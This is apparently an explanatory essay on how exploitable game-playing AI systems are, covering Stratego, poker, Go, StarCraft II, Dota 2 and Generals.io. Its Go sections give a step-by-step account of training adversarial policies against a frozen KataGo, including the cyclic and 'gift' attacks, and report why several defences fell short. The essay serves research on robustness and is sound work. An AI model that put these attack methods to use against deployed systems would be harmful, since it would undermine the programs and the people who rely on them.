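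During a game, a third network predicts the opponent's hidden pieces. Ataraxos samples possible boards from these predictions and plays out 1,000 continuations of 40 moves each. It then adjusts the probabilities of its possible next moves. Estimated move values range from −1 for a loss to 1 for a win. With the settings used in the match, an extra 0.01 in a move's estimated value raises the odds of playing it by about 58%.

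A second penalty keeps the adjusted probabilities close to those of the trained network. Without it, the program's Elo rating fell from 2,218 to 1,733, below the 2,095 of the network without search. The continuations use Ataraxos's own network for both sides, and without the penalty, the search picks moves that work only against that network's quirks. The guesses about hidden pieces are also based on the assumption that the opponent plays like Ataraxos. The penalty limits the harm from this assumption, but an adaptive opponent could deliberately try to play differently.

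In its main test, Ataraxos played 20 games over three weeks against Pim Niemeijer, a four-time world champion. Niemeijer knew that it would not adapt to him, and he earned extra money for each win or draw. Ataraxos won 15 games, drew 4 and lost 1. It arranged its pieces randomly for each game, so remembering earlier arrangements was of limited use. At the 2025 world championship, it won 38 of 40 games against attendees.

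Niemeijer had longer to adapt in Barrage, a faster version of Stratego with eight pieces a side. He first played 50 games against the network without search, winning 21, losing 26 and drawing 3. He then played 50 against the full program, which used the same distribution of starting arrangements and had a similar style. He won 14, lost 31 and drew 5. He did worse in the second set despite the practice, but the added search makes it hard to tell how much he had learned.

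These matches are better tests than DeepNash's because the opponent knew what he was facing and had a reason to search for weaknesses. But 20 games, or even 100, are too few for a thorough search. Sokota and colleagues report neither an estimate of exploitability nor a test against a program trained specifically to beat Ataraxos. Researchers have used such programs, called adversarial policies, to defeat superhuman Go systems. An adversarial policy could practise for millions of games, and the Stratego code is public, so other researchers could try to train one.

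### The price of exploiting a weak player

An equilibrium strategy may earn nothing extra from an opponent's mistakes. In Kuhn poker, the nit's only mistakes are that it folds too many queens and never bluffs. An equilibrium first player still loses 1/18 of a chip per hand to the nit, exactly as much as to a perfect opponent.

The best response to the nit wins 1/6 of a chip per hand instead. Suppose the first player switches to this strategy, betting every jack and king and always folding a queen to a bet. An opponent who notices can call with every queen and bluff with every jack, and the first player then loses half a chip per hand. Compared with equilibrium play, the switch gains 2/9 of a chip per hand if the opponent is a nit and loses 4/9 if the opponent adapts.

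Restricted Nash response, a method that Michael Johanson and colleagues introduced in 2007, lets the player choose how much of this risk to take. The program assumes that the opponent follows a given model with probability p and is otherwise free to do as much damage as possible, and it finds an equilibrium of this modified game. The result ranges from ordinary equilibrium play when p is 0 to a best response to the model when p is 1.

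Exploiting the nit is worthwhile only if the first player is more than two-thirds sure of the model (p > 2/3). The second player's equilibrium strategy is equivalent to being a nit two thirds of the time and a "loose" player, who calls with every queen and bluffs with every jack, the other third. The first player cannot average better than −1/18 against this mixture, so for every chip gained against the nit, the first player must lose at least two against the loose player. The trade-off can be better in larger games. In two-player Texas hold'em, Johanson and colleagues found counter-strategies that still profited from a suspected weakness but were much more robust than best responses.

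Safe exploitation is stricter, because the player must still secure the value of the game over the whole match. Sam Ganzfried and Tuomas Sandholm showed in 2015 that such a player may risk only what the opponent has already given away by mistake, not counting winnings from luck. Suppose a second player always calls a bet when holding a jack. An equilibrium player who always bets kings then gains an extra 1/6 of a chip per hand on average. Over eight hands, this adds up to 4/3 of a chip, enough to cover three hands of a strategy with an exploitability of 4/9 of a chip per hand. The nit gives nothing away against equilibrium play, so a player who insists on full safety can never start exploiting it.

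### Programs that learn to exploit

Two programs from 2026 use opponents' past hands to try to recognise and exploit weak players. Murgoci and colleagues trained one of them, AlphaExploitem, against strong and past versions of itself and against simple rule-based players, such as one that nearly always raises. In Leduc hold'em it won about 1.1 big blinds per hand from the simple players. It won about half as much when the researchers hid the record of earlier hands, which means that much of its profit came from adapting to the opponent.

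*StratFormer* first learns to predict opponents while playing an equilibrium strategy, and then learns to exploit them. In training, it is pushed less towards equilibrium play the more exploitable the opponent is, and not at all once exploitability reaches 0.4 big blinds per hand. Across 12 test opponents, the program earned an average of 0.106 big blinds per hand more than equilibrium play. Most of this gain came from one extremely aggressive opponent, and the average gain against the other 11 was about 0.04. Against a moderate version of a player who calls too often, the program earned 0.17 less than equilibrium play, apparently because it bluffed too much against an opponent who rarely folded.

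Both programs rely on opponents that don't adapt. Murgoci and colleagues explicitly assume that their weak players don't. One of their test opponents switches between two styles on a fixed schedule, every 50 hands. During training, AlphaExploitem played past versions of itself that react to earlier hands, but the researchers didn't measure its results against opponents that change in response to it. *StratFormer* leaves opponents that change strategy during a match to future work.

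Both papers measure safety by how well their programs do against an equilibrium strategy. AlphaExploitem came close to breaking even in Leduc hold'em, and *StratFormer* reports a loss of 0.05 big blinds per hand. This test can miss large weaknesses because an equilibrium player doesn't try to exploit anyone. In Kuhn poker, the strategy that exploits the nit loses 1/18 of a chip per hand to an equilibrium opponent, the same as perfect play. An opponent who adapts can win half a chip per hand from it. A better test would train an opponent over whole sessions, so that it could imitate a weak player for many hands and change style once the program had begun to exploit it.

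## Superhuman Go programs beaten by weak opponents

Nobody can compute a best response to a strong Go program, but researchers can train an opponent to search for one. An opponent trained this way won almost every game against a program far stronger than any human, although beginners could beat the trained opponent.

In Go, two players take turns placing black and white stones on a 19×19 grid. Connected stones of one colour form a group, and the empty points next to a group are its liberties. A player captures a group by filling its last liberty. Two passes in a row end the game, and the player who controls more of the board wins.

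Both Go players always see the full state of the game, so Go has a deterministic strategy that nobody can exploit. In the matches described here, White got 6.5 extra points for moving second. The half point rules out ties, so a perfect player who alternates colours would win at least half its games against anyone. But Go has about 10¹⁷² possible positions, far too many for any computer to work through, so Go programs learn an approximation of perfect play. Unlike in matching pennies, where an opponent can exploit any deterministic rule, an opponent in Go can exploit only the errors in this approximation.

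### Training an opponent for one program

KataGo, a free program developed mainly by David Wu, was the strongest publicly available Go program when Wang, Gleave and colleagues attacked it in *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs* (2022). Its neural network gives a probability for each possible next move and estimates the chance of winning. Before each move, KataGo also searches ahead by adding positions one at a time to a tree of possible continuations. Each addition is called a "visit", so more visits mean more search. Without search, the network plays like a weak professional. With 512 visits per move, its estimated rating was about 650 Elo points above the world's top player, enough to win about 98% of games.

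The method comes from simulated robotics, where in 2020 Adam Gleave and colleagues trained adversarial policies against humanoids that had learned to compete by self-play. KataGo was a much harder target than those humanoids, which performed well below human level and might have lost only because they were weak.

The adversary had no special powers during a game and could only place stones or pass. In training, it could query KataGo's network about any position but couldn't see the network's internal parameters. KataGo itself stayed frozen. These conditions match those of someone who has a working copy of a released program. The training worked as follows:

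1. Start with a small network that knows nothing about Go. It needs about a fiftieth of the computation that KataGo's network needs per position.
2. Play games against KataGo, and learn only from the adversary's own turns.
3. When searching ahead, use KataGo's network to predict KataGo's replies.
4. Begin with early, weak versions of KataGo. Whenever the adversary wins often enough, move to a later version or give KataGo more search.

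In ordinary self-play, a program searches as if its opponent chose moves the same way it does. Step 3 instead uses a nearly accurate model of the opponent, although this model usually leaves out KataGo's search.

### A first weakness and a patch

The first adversary won 99.9% of its games against KataGo playing without search. Training it took the equivalent of about 20 days on one V100 graphics processor, or 0.13% of the compute used to train KataGo. The adversary secured one corner of the board and left scattered stones elsewhere. KataGo then passed, the adversary passed too, and the game ended. Under the scoring rules, KataGo got no points for areas that still contained enemy stones. In a sample of 250 games, KataGo's network predicted after its final move that it would win by about 135 points on average, but it lost by 86 once the adversary passed. An earlier version of KataGo passed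 so readily that, without search, it lost every game to an opponent playing random legal moves.

Some people objected that KataGo was only behaving as human players do, since people usually agree on which stones are dead without playing the game out. Wang and colleagues replied that they had switched off KataGo's options for human-style play and that KataGo had trained under the rules they used. However, the trick no longer worked when KataGo searched with 32 or more visits per move.

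Wang and colleagues added a simple patch that forbade KataGo from passing while it had moves left outside its own secure territory, and the adversary then lost all 1,000 test games. But the patch created a new weakness. In some positions, whichever player moves first in an area loses stones there, so both should leave it alone. The patched program wasn't allowed to pass, so it had to play the losing move. Another adversary learned to set up such positions, and it beat the patched program but lost to the original.

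### The cyclic attack

Repeating the attack on the patched program exposed a much more serious weakness. The new adversary places a small group of stones that looks dead and lets KataGo surround it with a connected ring of stones. The adversary then slowly surrounds the ring and captures all of it at once, which is usually enough to win the game.

In one game that the researchers analysed, KataGo's estimated chance of winning was above 90% before the tenth move. The adversary began its inside group around move 20 and started to encircle the ring around move 74. Until move 189, KataGo could have saved the ring with moves that even a player with a few months' experience might have found. Its estimate typically stays above 99% for most of a game and often collapses only one move before the capture.

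David Wu's suggested explanation is that a Go network estimates a group's liberties by passing information along its connected stones. In a ring, the information may travel all the way round without any sign that it has returned to its starting point, so the network counts the same liberties several times and rates the ring as very safe. Self-play rarely produces rings, so training did little to correct the mistake.

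Experiments on the network fit this account. Wang and colleagues broke a ring by changing one or two stones, which left the state of the game almost the same but greatly changed the network's evaluation. The change was concentrated in a few internal channels. Later training on ring positions affected the same channels, though these channels may reflect the error rather than cause it.

Training the adversary took 2,223 GPU-days, about 14% of the estimated compute used to train KataGo. That estimate was a lower bound, and the share is about 10% according to later work. The adversary played about a million training games, less than 2% of the number KataGo played. An earlier version, trained with half as much compute, won 94% of games against the patched program at 4,096 visits.

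### More search helps but doesn't solve the problem

The adversary's win rate varied with how much KataGo searched and whether it had the passing patch. At 4,096 visits per move, the adversary won 97.3% of 1,000 games against the original KataGo and 95.7% against the patched one, according to the project's website, *Adversarial policies in Go*. It won 82% of games at a million visits and 72% at ten million. The last two figures come from only 50 games each, so the true rate at ten million visits could plausibly be from 58% to 84%. A search of ten million visits takes over an hour per move even on a powerful home computer.

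A perfect player who alternates colours would win at least 50% of games, but KataGo won 2.7% at 4,096 visits. If the games were split evenly between the colours, its exploitability is at least 47 percentage points, close to the maximum of 50. Its expected 98% win rate against the world's best player does not indicate how exploitable it is.

More search improves KataGo's judgement. Wang and colleagues took ten positions in which KataGo, using 1,600 visits, had missed its last chance to win. With 500,000 visits, it found a winning move in eight of them. But an adversary trained against a program that searches more can set traps that take more moves to complete. In games won by an older adversary, the fastest capture was an average of 6.4 moves after KataGo's last chance to win. The average was 8.4 moves for the fully trained adversary, playing against KataGo with ten million visits. The researchers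 also tested five positions from games KataGo had lost with a million visits, and it still chose a losing move in all five when given a billion.

### Wins against other programs and wins by people

Without further training, the adversary won 6.1% of its games against Leela Zero and 3.5% against ELF OpenGo, two other superhuman programs. These rates are low, but even the best human players almost never beat either program. The adversary's search predicted replies as if the opponent were KataGo, so its predictions for these two programs were often wrong.

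People adapted the attack better than the adversary did. Kellin Pelrine, a Go expert on the research team, studied the adversary's games and then played without computer help. He won 14 of 15 games against the strongest bot available on the Go server KGS, a version of KataGo run by someone outside the team. He also won after giving the bot nine extra stones at the start, an advantage that would make a professional virtually certain to beat anyone. He beat KataGo and Leela Zero even when they searched with 100,000 visits per move. Other people have used the attack against ELF OpenGo, Leela Zero, Sai and the closed-source program FineArt.

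A developer therefore can't rely on keeping a program's network secret to protect it, because an attacker can find a weakness in an open program, learn how the attack works and try it on a closed one.

The adversary plays badly. A team member who was new to Go beat it by 36.5 points in one game and 65.5 in another. In a month of public play on KGS, it played over 2,300 games and reached a rank of about 17 kyu, a novice level. Its search modelled these players as if they were KataGo, which may have lost it some games, but Wang and colleagues doubt that a better model would have helped much.

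Amateurs beat the adversary, the adversary beats KataGo, and KataGo beats amateurs. Under the spinning-top hypothesis, such cycles become rarer at the highest levels of skill, and they may well be rare among ordinary good players. This cycle, however, includes both novices and a program better than every professional, and it was found by training the adversary specifically to beat that program.

### Three defences

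After the attack became public, KataGo's developers began training the program to resist it. In *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?*, Tseng, McLean and colleagues (2025) tested this defence and two of their own: repeated rounds of attack and defence, and a different type of neural network. They trained new adversaries against each defended program.

The table gives each adversary's total training compute as a share of the compute used to train the program it attacked. The win rates depend on the program's visits per move, which are shown in brackets.

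| Program | Attack | Adversary's compute | Adversary's win rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| KataGo, June 2022, no defence | Original cyclic | 10% | 97% (4,096), 72% (10 million) |
| KataGo, December 2023, trained on example positions | Gift | 6% | 91% (512) |
| KataGo, December 2023 | New cyclic | 13% | 65% (4,096), 27% (65,536) |
| KataGo, May 2024, trained on more positions | Larger cyclic | 9% | 75% (4,096), 56% (65,536) |
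| Nine rounds of attack and defence | Ninth-round cyclic | 26% | 59% (4,096), 42% (65,536) |
| Nine rounds of attack and defence | Separately trained cyclic | 5% | 81% (512), 4% (4,096) |
| Vision transformer | Adapted cyclic | 467% | 78% (65,536) |

Tseng and colleagues used standards less strict than perfect play. A program fails one of them if it loses games that an ordinary player could have saved by taking over for a few moves. All the defended programs failed this test, because an amateur who took over at the right moment could almost always block the attacks.

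### Learning from examples of the attack

In December 2022 Wu began starting 0.08% of KataGo's self-play games from positions with rings. He chose many of the positions in sets that showed the same group with different numbers of liberties. The share later grew to a few tenths of a percent as players found more examples.

With this defence, KataGo beat the original adversary in 94.1% of games by May 2023, even without search, according to a later page of *Adversarial policies in Go*. Wang and colleagues then trained the adversary for another 1,155 GPU-days, and it won 47% of games against the May 2023 network at 4,096 visits and 7 of 40 at 100,000 visits. The extra training also made the adversary more specialised, and its win rate against the undefended 2022 network fell from 97% to 56%.

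Tseng and colleagues attacked a KataGo network from December 2023, which had had a full year of this training. Their new cyclic adversary nearly always built the same shape inside the ring. They suspect that KataGo had learned to handle most other shapes. Their summary for general readers, *Beyond the Board*, concludes that this network is harder to attack but its defences are still incomplete.

They found another weakness by restarting from an early adversary that had not yet learned to use rings. In the "gift" attack, KataGo gives away two stones for no good reason and expects to capture one back. The rule against repeating an earlier board position makes this recapture illegal, and a group that KataGo had treated as dead comes back to life. KataGo had trained under that rule, and its network receives a signal marking the moves it forbids. The attack becomes much less effective beyond about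 1,000 visits, but KataGo is already superhuman at 64.

Wu added positions from both new attacks in February 2024. By May, the new cyclic adversary's win rate at 4,096 visits had dropped from 65% to 3%, and the gift adversary lost all 200 of its test games at 512 visits. With only 293 more GPU-days of training, Tseng and colleagues then got an older cyclic adversary to beat the May network. This adversary built a larger ring. Pelrine copied its attack by hand against the December 2023 network and succeeded on his third attempt at 4,096 visits. The narrower attack on that network had taken him over 20 attempts at 512 visits.

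### Nine rounds of attack and defence

Tseng and colleagues then automated the contest. In each round, they trained KataGo against a frozen copy of the latest adversary until KataGo's results stopped improving, and then trained the adversary against the new KataGo. Games against the adversary made up 18% of KataGo's training games, and the rest were self-play to preserve its general skill. They ran nine rounds, and because each round ended with training the adversary, KataGo never trained against the final version.

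With at least 16 visits, each new version of KataGo won most games against the adversary it had trained against and against all earlier adversaries. Each new adversary could beat all the earlier versions of KataGo. Whichever side had trained last had the advantage, but both sides kept what they had learned, so old strategies didn't become useful again as they do in rock-paper-scissors.

The adversaries varied the ring's size and position and the stones inside it, but they kept using rings. A person who understands how to defend against one version can defend against them all, whereas KataGo had to learn each variation separately.

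The researchers trained two more adversaries without access to the intermediate versions to test whether the program could resist attacks from outside the contest. Both learned new forms of the cyclic attack that won most games at 512 visits and very few at 4,096. This is real progress over the 2022 network, but the results don't prove that the program is safe at higher visit counts. The original adversary made little progress for hundreds of GPU-days before it suddenly found a strategy that worked against a searching opponent, so a failed attack may only need more training. The ninth-round adversary never trained against more than 512 visits and still won 42% of games at 65,536.

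The defence also made the program slightly weaker at ordinary Go. The undefended 2022 network beat it in 66% of games at 4,096 visits.

### A different kind of network

KataGo uses a convolutional network, which processes the board by combining information from small neighbouring areas. Wu suggested that such a network might learn a local rule for deciding whether a group is safe, and that the rule might fail for large groups. A vision transformer might avoid this mistake because it can compare distant parts of the board directly.

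Tseng and colleagues trained a Go program built on a vision transformer from scratch, using 563 GPU-days of self-play. At 65,536 visits, its estimated rating was slightly above the highest any human had reached. It won two of three games against professionals and lost the other after misplaying a complicated opening that had also troubled early versions of KataGo.

The original adversary, which had not trained against this program, won 2.5% of its games against it at 512 visits. After 409 GPU-days of further training, the adversary won 78% at 65,536 visits. That further training took about 73% as much compute as training the program, and the adversary's total was several times the program's because the original attack on KataGo had already used a lot of compute. Pelrine found this attack the easiest of the cyclic attacks to copy by hand.

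The researchers also built a ring position on an 11×11 board that Black should win. At 512 visits, the program estimated White's chance of winning at 80%. When they changed one stone to break the ring, the estimate fell to 2%. The mistake therefore also occurs with rings small enough for the network to take in, though a much deeper transformer might still avoid it.

As the program trained, it became better at Go but also more vulnerable to the attack at low levels of search. A small convolutional network trained for comparison showed the same pattern. Part of the reason may be that stronger programs have learned not to make unnecessary defensive moves. Wang and colleagues observed that an early version of KataGo often escaped an early form of their attack because it made many such moves, as beginners do.

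### Why some published figures disagree

Tseng and colleagues report in their introduction that renewed training raised an adversary's win rate against KataGo's defended version from 0% to 92%, and that an adversary beat the nine-round program 90% of the time. They don't give the number of visits for either result. The lower rates in the table come from matches at 4,096 visits or more, so they don't contradict the higher ones.

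The compute shares also depend on which training is counted. The paper's figure of 8% for the 92% attack seems to include only the training each side received after the original attack, roughly 1,450 GPU-days for the adversary and 18,400 for KataGo. Counting all the training on both sides gives 9%.

*Robust Agents in Open-Ended Worlds* (December 2025) still cites the win rate above 97% for the attack on KataGo. That figure applies to the June 2022 network, from before KataGo had any training against rings. The May 2024 network is the most recent one that Tseng and colleagues attacked. That same month, KataGo's developers began releasing a larger type of network, which the researchers did not test.

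### One bug or many

Go programmers have dealt with other blind spots one at a time. Many programs misjudge ladders, in which one player chases a group diagonally across the board and the result depends on stones far away. Wu fixed this in KataGo by adding a hand-written ladder calculation to the network's input. For one notoriously complicated opening, he added many examples to the training games. If rings are one more special case, enough examples should eventually fix this blind spot too.

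In a forum discussion of *There are (probably) no superhuman Go AIs*, one possibility raised was that KataGo evaluates groups almost correctly and has one or two bugs that extra training could remove. The other, described as much more worrying, was that it has so many errors that a new adversary could always find another. The later experiments fall between the two. KataGo still lost to a larger ring after 1.4 years of training on ring positions, which is hard to call a simple bug. But nearly all the attacks that still work when KataGo searches heavily use rings, so there is little sign of an endless variety of unrelated weaknesses.

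That similarity may partly reflect how the researchers searched. Most of their adversaries started from earlier ones that already used rings. Of the two that started from versions that had not yet learned to use rings, one found the gift attack and the other found rings again.

The meaning of "superhuman" in the forum post's title is also unclear. KataGo is superhuman against people who play normally, but not against people who know the cyclic attack.

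One commenter in the Alignment Forum discussion of *Beyond the Board* had suspected that convolutional networks caused the weakness, but dropped that explanation after seeing the transformer results. The commenter also thought that some of the newer attacks work by placing the loss just too many moves ahead for the network to detect. This fits the gift attack, in which the loss comes a small, fixed number of moves after KataGo's mistake and more search reveals it. It explains less about the attacks with larger rings, which still won most games at 65,536 visits.

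### Self-play and rare positions

Tseng and colleagues suspect that self-play causes this weakness. A program that only plays opponents with its own strength and way of judging positions is unlikely to explore strange positions. It may learn a method for judging groups that works in all its own games but fails badly on groups that form rings. The programs known to be vulnerable all seem to use similar training, although the designs of the closed ones aren't public.

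The evidence for this explanation is indirect. The transformer experiment makes convolution an unlikely cause, but the cause could still be self-play or neural networks in general. To distinguish between these, someone would have to train a comparably strong Go program in another way and attack it. The nine-round defence included games against a different opponent and still failed, though it used only one frozen adversary at a time.

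Self-play alone can't fully explain KataGo's weakness, because the poker program Cepheus also learned by playing both seats and is still almost unexploitable. Cepheus's training also covered situations that its own play avoided, whereas KataGo learns mainly from the positions that its own games reach. Nothing in KataGo's training limits its errors in other positions, and an adversary can steer the game into those positions.

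Tseng and colleagues propose training against populations of varied strategies, or using DeepNash's method of keeping self-play from cycling through the same strategies. These methods have better theoretical support than ordinary self-play, but the Go experiments did not test either.

### Average results and worst cases

The broadest interpretation is that good average performance doesn't produce good worst-case performance. Image classifiers and language models also fail on inputs designed to mislead them. Such failures should be easier to prevent in Go, because an attacker has only a limited set of legal moves, the game is already a contest, and making a program harder to exploit need not make it weaker, since perfect play would be both strong and unexploitable. Thousands of enthusiasts and professionals had used KataGo since 2019, and Wang and colleagues know of no one who had exploited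 the ring weakness before.

There is also evidence of such a gap beyond rings. Wang and colleagues built a position in which Black can always win by following one simple rule for connecting its groups. When KataGo played both sides, Black lost 40% of the time. Finbarr Timbers and colleagues at DeepMind trained an opponent against a copy of AlphaZero. The opponent won 90% of games when the copy played without search and 65% when it used 800 visits.

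These examples all come from Go, and Wang and colleagues acknowledge that Go programs may be unusually vulnerable. The results show that a program can be superhuman on average and still have serious weaknesses. They don't show how common such weaknesses are in other systems, or what resources an attacker would need to find them.

Over the nine rounds, training the adversaries took 18 times as much compute as training KataGo to resist them. Methods that find attacks with less compute would therefore let a defender train against many more of them. *Robust Agents in Open-Ended Worlds* (2025) describes one such method, MADRID, which searches directly for situations in which a program does badly, without training an adversary. Tseng and colleagues also want programs to learn more from each attack, so that seeing a few rings would protect them against the rest.

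Another option is to keep updating the defender. In the ninth round, training KataGo to resist the latest adversary took 85 GPU-days, and training the next adversary to beat it took 1,005. A developer who can update a program after every new attack therefore uses much less compute per round than the attacker does. But the developer has to notice the attack first, and anyone who keeps using an old copy remains vulnerable.

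## StarCraft II, Dota 2 and Generals.io agents in public play

KataGo's attackers could practise against a copy of the program as much as they liked, but most opponents of a released system can learn only from their own matches against it. Developers often test systems under those conditions on a public ladder, which matches players of similar strength and adjusts their ratings after every game. How well a high ranking indicates robustness depends on how often the same opponents return and whether they know they are playing an AI.

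### How the AlphaStar league worked

In StarCraft II, two players gather resources, build armies and try to destroy each other's buildings on a map that each can only partly see. Each player chooses one of three races, Terran, Protoss or Zerg, which have different units. An army that beats one kind of opponent may lose to another, so an agent trained by plain self-play can cycle through the same strategies without improving.

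DeepMind's AlphaStar, which Vinyals, Babuschkin and colleagues, in *Grandmaster level in StarCraft II using multi-agent reinforcement learning*, presented in 2019, began by imitating people. Its networks learned to predict human moves from 971,000 recorded games, which was enough to rank above 84% of human players. Twelve agents then spent 44 days playing in a league. The league regularly saved frozen copies of them as new opponents and ended up with almost 900. The agents differed mainly in whom they played:

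- **Main agents** (three, one per race) were the ones DeepMind meant to use. They played 35% of their games against the current main agents and 50% against all past players. The other 15% were against past main exploiters and old main players that they could no longer beat.
- **Main exploiters** (three) played only main agents and looked for their weaknesses. Once an exploiter beat all three main agents in over 70% of games, or ran out of time, the league saved a copy and reset the exploiter to the network that imitated people.
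- **League exploiters** (six) played all past players, looking for strategies that nobody in the league could beat. The league saved a copy when one beat every player in over 70% of games, or when its time ran out, and then reset it with a probability of 25%.

When a main agent played past opponents, it met the hardest ones most often. If the agent wins a share x of its games against an opponent, it meets that opponent with probability proportional to (1 − x)^p, where a larger p concentrates games on the hardest opponents. For example, if p is 2 and the agent wins 95%, 50% and 20% of its games against three opponents, it plays them in 0.3%, 28% and 72% of games, respectively. It never plays an opponent that it always beats. Main exploiters and struggling main agents used x(1 − x) instead, which favours evenly matched opponents, because an agent that loses every game learns little.

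Each part of the league addresses a different way that training can cycle through strategies without overall progress. Games against past players keep an agent from forgetting how to beat old strategies while it learns to beat new ones. The preference for hard opponents matters when a counter-strategy is strong but rare. If only one player in a league of 900 used such a strategy, an agent whose opponents were chosen evenly would face it in about one game in 900, and losing those games would barely lower its win rate.

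Main exploiters search for cycles like the one in Go. Ordinary self-play is unlikely to find these cycles because the specialist that beats the best player is a poor player in general. League exploiters search for strategies that are missing from the league, like scissors in a league that has only rock and paper.

### What the league added

Vinyals and colleagues tested the parts separately in smaller experiments, with one map and only Protoss players. The last column shows how well a mixture of each league's players, in equilibrium proportions, does against another league's mixture.

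| League | Main agents' Elo rating | Relative population performance |
|---|---|---|
| Main agents only | 1540 | 6% |
| With main exploiters | 1693 | 35% |
| With league exploiters too | 1824 | 62% |

On the paper's rating scale, the total gain of 284 points corresponds to winning about three quarters of games.

Another experiment shows that agents can forget how to beat past versions with little effect on their rating. Agents trained by self-play alone reached a rating of 1519, almost the same as the 1540 of agents that also played past opponents. But their win rate against the past version they found hardest to beat averaged 46%, compared with 71% for the agents that also played past opponents.

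The full league contained about 3 million rock-paper-scissors trios with at least one exploiter and about 200 made up entirely of main agents, counting only trios in which every win rate was at least 70%. Most possible trios include an exploiter, but that explains only a small part of the difference. The main agents had mostly stopped forming these cycles among themselves, while the exploiters continued to supply strategies from the middle of the spinning top.

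The main exploiters also became less successful as training went on, and the main agents improved against 17 strategies that the researchers had kept out of the league, such as early attacks with flying units. Vinyals and colleagues take both as signs of growing robustness. This is good evidence, but it comes from the project's own tests. Every exploiter used the same learning method, started from the same imitation of human play and had limited time before its next reset, so they could all have missed an attack that needed longer to develop, like the cyclic attack on KataGo. The league also depended on people for much of its variety. In the smaller experiments, an agent trained without human data reached a rating of only 149.

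### Ninety anonymous games

DeepMind entered AlphaStar on Battle.net, StarCraft II's official ladder. The final agents played 30 games with each race and reached Grandmaster, the highest league, with all three. They were rated above 99.8% of the roughly 90,000 ranked players on the European server.

AlphaStar played only people who had agreed to take part in the experiment, so its opponents knew they might meet it. But most players on the ladder had agreed, and AlphaStar used anonymous account names, as many people do. In an earlier round of testing, it lost its anonymity after 50 games, and DeepMind stopped the round while its rating was still rising. DeepMind used several accounts for the final games, partly to make AlphaStar harder to recognise.

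Anonymous play was a sensible way to measure AlphaStar's strength, since opponents who recognised it might have played differently. But a player who beat it with an odd strategy had no reliable way to find it again and reuse that strategy. Vinyals and colleagues acknowledge that the test doesn't directly measure how exploitable AlphaStar is under repeated play.

Ninety games are also too few to reveal rare strategies. If 1% of opponents used a strategy that always beat AlphaStar, there would be a 40% chance that AlphaStar never faced it in those games.

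The StarCraft II professional Grzegorz "MaNa" Komincz lost all five games of a series against an early version of AlphaStar in December 2018, then won a follow-up game. But he won against a new prototype that had to view the map through a camera, as people do, so the win doesn't show that he had learned to beat the first version.

### The OpenAI Five arena

In Dota 2, two teams of five each try to destroy the other's base. In April 2019 the program OpenAI Five beat the world champions, OG, in two consecutive games (OpenAI, 2019). OpenAI then let anyone play against it from 18 to 21 April, partly to look for exploits, according to PCGamesInsider.biz's *Over 99 per cent of players couldn't beat OpenAI's Dota 2 bot*. Before the public games began, Irpan (2019) wrote on his blog that he expected somebody to find a "cheese" strategy, a trick that the program would handle badly.

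Unlike AlphaStar's opponents, these teams knew which system they were playing and could play it again. Press reports described it as the same system that had beaten OG, though they don't establish that OpenAI left it unchanged all weekend. The games used restricted rules, with only some of Dota 2's characters available.

OpenAI Five won 7,215 competitive games and lost 42, a win rate of 99.4%, according to Engadget's *OpenAI's 'Dota 2' bot won 7,215 games against humans in three days* (2019). Packt Hub reports that the human side abandoned 3,140 of the games OpenAI Five won. Without those, the win rate is 99.0%. The 99.4% is the share of games won, although Vinyals and colleagues describe it as the share of online players that OpenAI Five defeated.

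OpenAI Five's 42 losses were unevenly spread among the teams that beat it. GamesBeat reports that one team won ten games, three teams won three in a row and four won two in a row. It also reports 115 winning players, most of them in the game's top rank. These figures are consistent with another 15 teams winning once each, for a total of 23 teams of five. The eight repeat winners would then account for 27 of the losses.

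The most successful team won all ten of its games and kept using the same strategy, split-pushing, according to ONE Esports' *OpenAI's Bots Trounced Humans 7215 to 42 in Dota 2*. In split-pushing, players spread out and attack different parts of the map instead of meeting the enemy in one big fight. Luck is an unlikely explanation, because a team with an even chance in each game would win ten in a row only about once in 1,000 attempts. It is more likely that split-pushing exposed a real weakness in the system than that the team was simply very strong, because the world champions had just lost to the same system twice.

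OpenAI Five was almost unbeatable for a typical team, but at least one team seems to have learned to beat it reliably within a long weekend. Most people had little chance to do the same, because players spent an average of two and a half hours with the system, enough for only a few full games. One person spent nearly 30 hours. If the arena had stayed open longer, other teams could have copied the winning strategy.

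### A Generals.io agent without a population

Generals.io is a simpler war game with several thousand players. Each player starts with one general on a grid, spreads out to raise a larger army and wins by capturing the other general. Players see only their own cells and the ones next to them.

*Superhuman AI for Generals.io Using Self-Play Reinforcement Learning* (Straka, Lisý and Schmid, 2026) describes an agent trained without a league or human games. The agent learned only by playing against its current self, and its reward depended only on whether it won or lost. Training took seven days on four graphics processors.

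Straka (2026), in *Superhuman Generals.io agent from self-play reinforcement learning*, reports that plain self-play in an earlier project always produced an extremely aggressive agent. It reached the ladder's top 100, but people who knew how to defend could beat it. Adding rewards for gaining territory and a pool of three past versions as opponents raised it to the top 25. The new agent dropped both additions and had roughly 1,800 times as much practice. Judging by results against people, the extra practice may have made the pool unnecessary.

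The parameters of the new agent's released network are a running average over roughly the last thousand rounds of training, which partly resembles playing past opponents. Straka and colleagues suggest that this preserves ways of handling opponents that the newest version no longer meets. The regret guarantees for average play don't cover averaged parameters. But from the 4,000th round of training on, the averaged network beat the newest one at every checkpoint, by an average of 65 Elo points, which corresponds to winning about 59% of games.

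From 8 April to 8 June 2026, the same version of the agent played on the public ladder under two account names. It won 946 of 1,147 rated games and came first in all ten weekly standings. Its opponents included Mithraaaa, whom the community regards as the best player of all time, and shimatetsu, who shared the highest rating any human reached in those two months. According to Straka, both knew they were playing a bot. The table gives the agent's wins first.

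| Opponent | 8 April to 8 June | Later, up to 20 September | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mithraaaa | 184–65 | 5–2 | 189–67 |
| shimatetsu | 25–17 | 7–1 | 32–18 |

The results show no sign that practice helped either player. The agent won 72% of its games against the two players in the first period and 80% (12 of 15) afterwards. But with only 15 games in the later period, the agent's true win rate could be anywhere from 52% to 96%, so the players may have improved without it showing in the results.

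A better test would follow Mithraaaa's results through the 249 games of the first two months. Straka and colleagues don't report this, although the replays are public. The tally on Straka's web page can't be used instead, because it must count a different set of games. It lists more wins against shimatetsu than the paper gives for the first two months, but from fewer games.

Even so, of the three agents, this one has the best evidence that people can't easily learn to beat it. An expert who knew what he was facing played the same version hundreds of times and still lost about three quarters of the games. It is unclear how hard he tried to find a trick that would work every time, instead of just playing well.

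Other programmers have since built on the published agent and simulator, and Straka reports that the agent has slipped to second place. A stronger all-round player could have overtaken it without exploiting any particular weakness. Straka and colleagues do not report training an adversary against the frozen agent, which took 672 GPU-hours to train. If an attack needed the same share of compute as the cyclic attack on KataGo, about 10%, it would take less than a day on four GPUs.

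### Insiders, outsiders and scripted opponents

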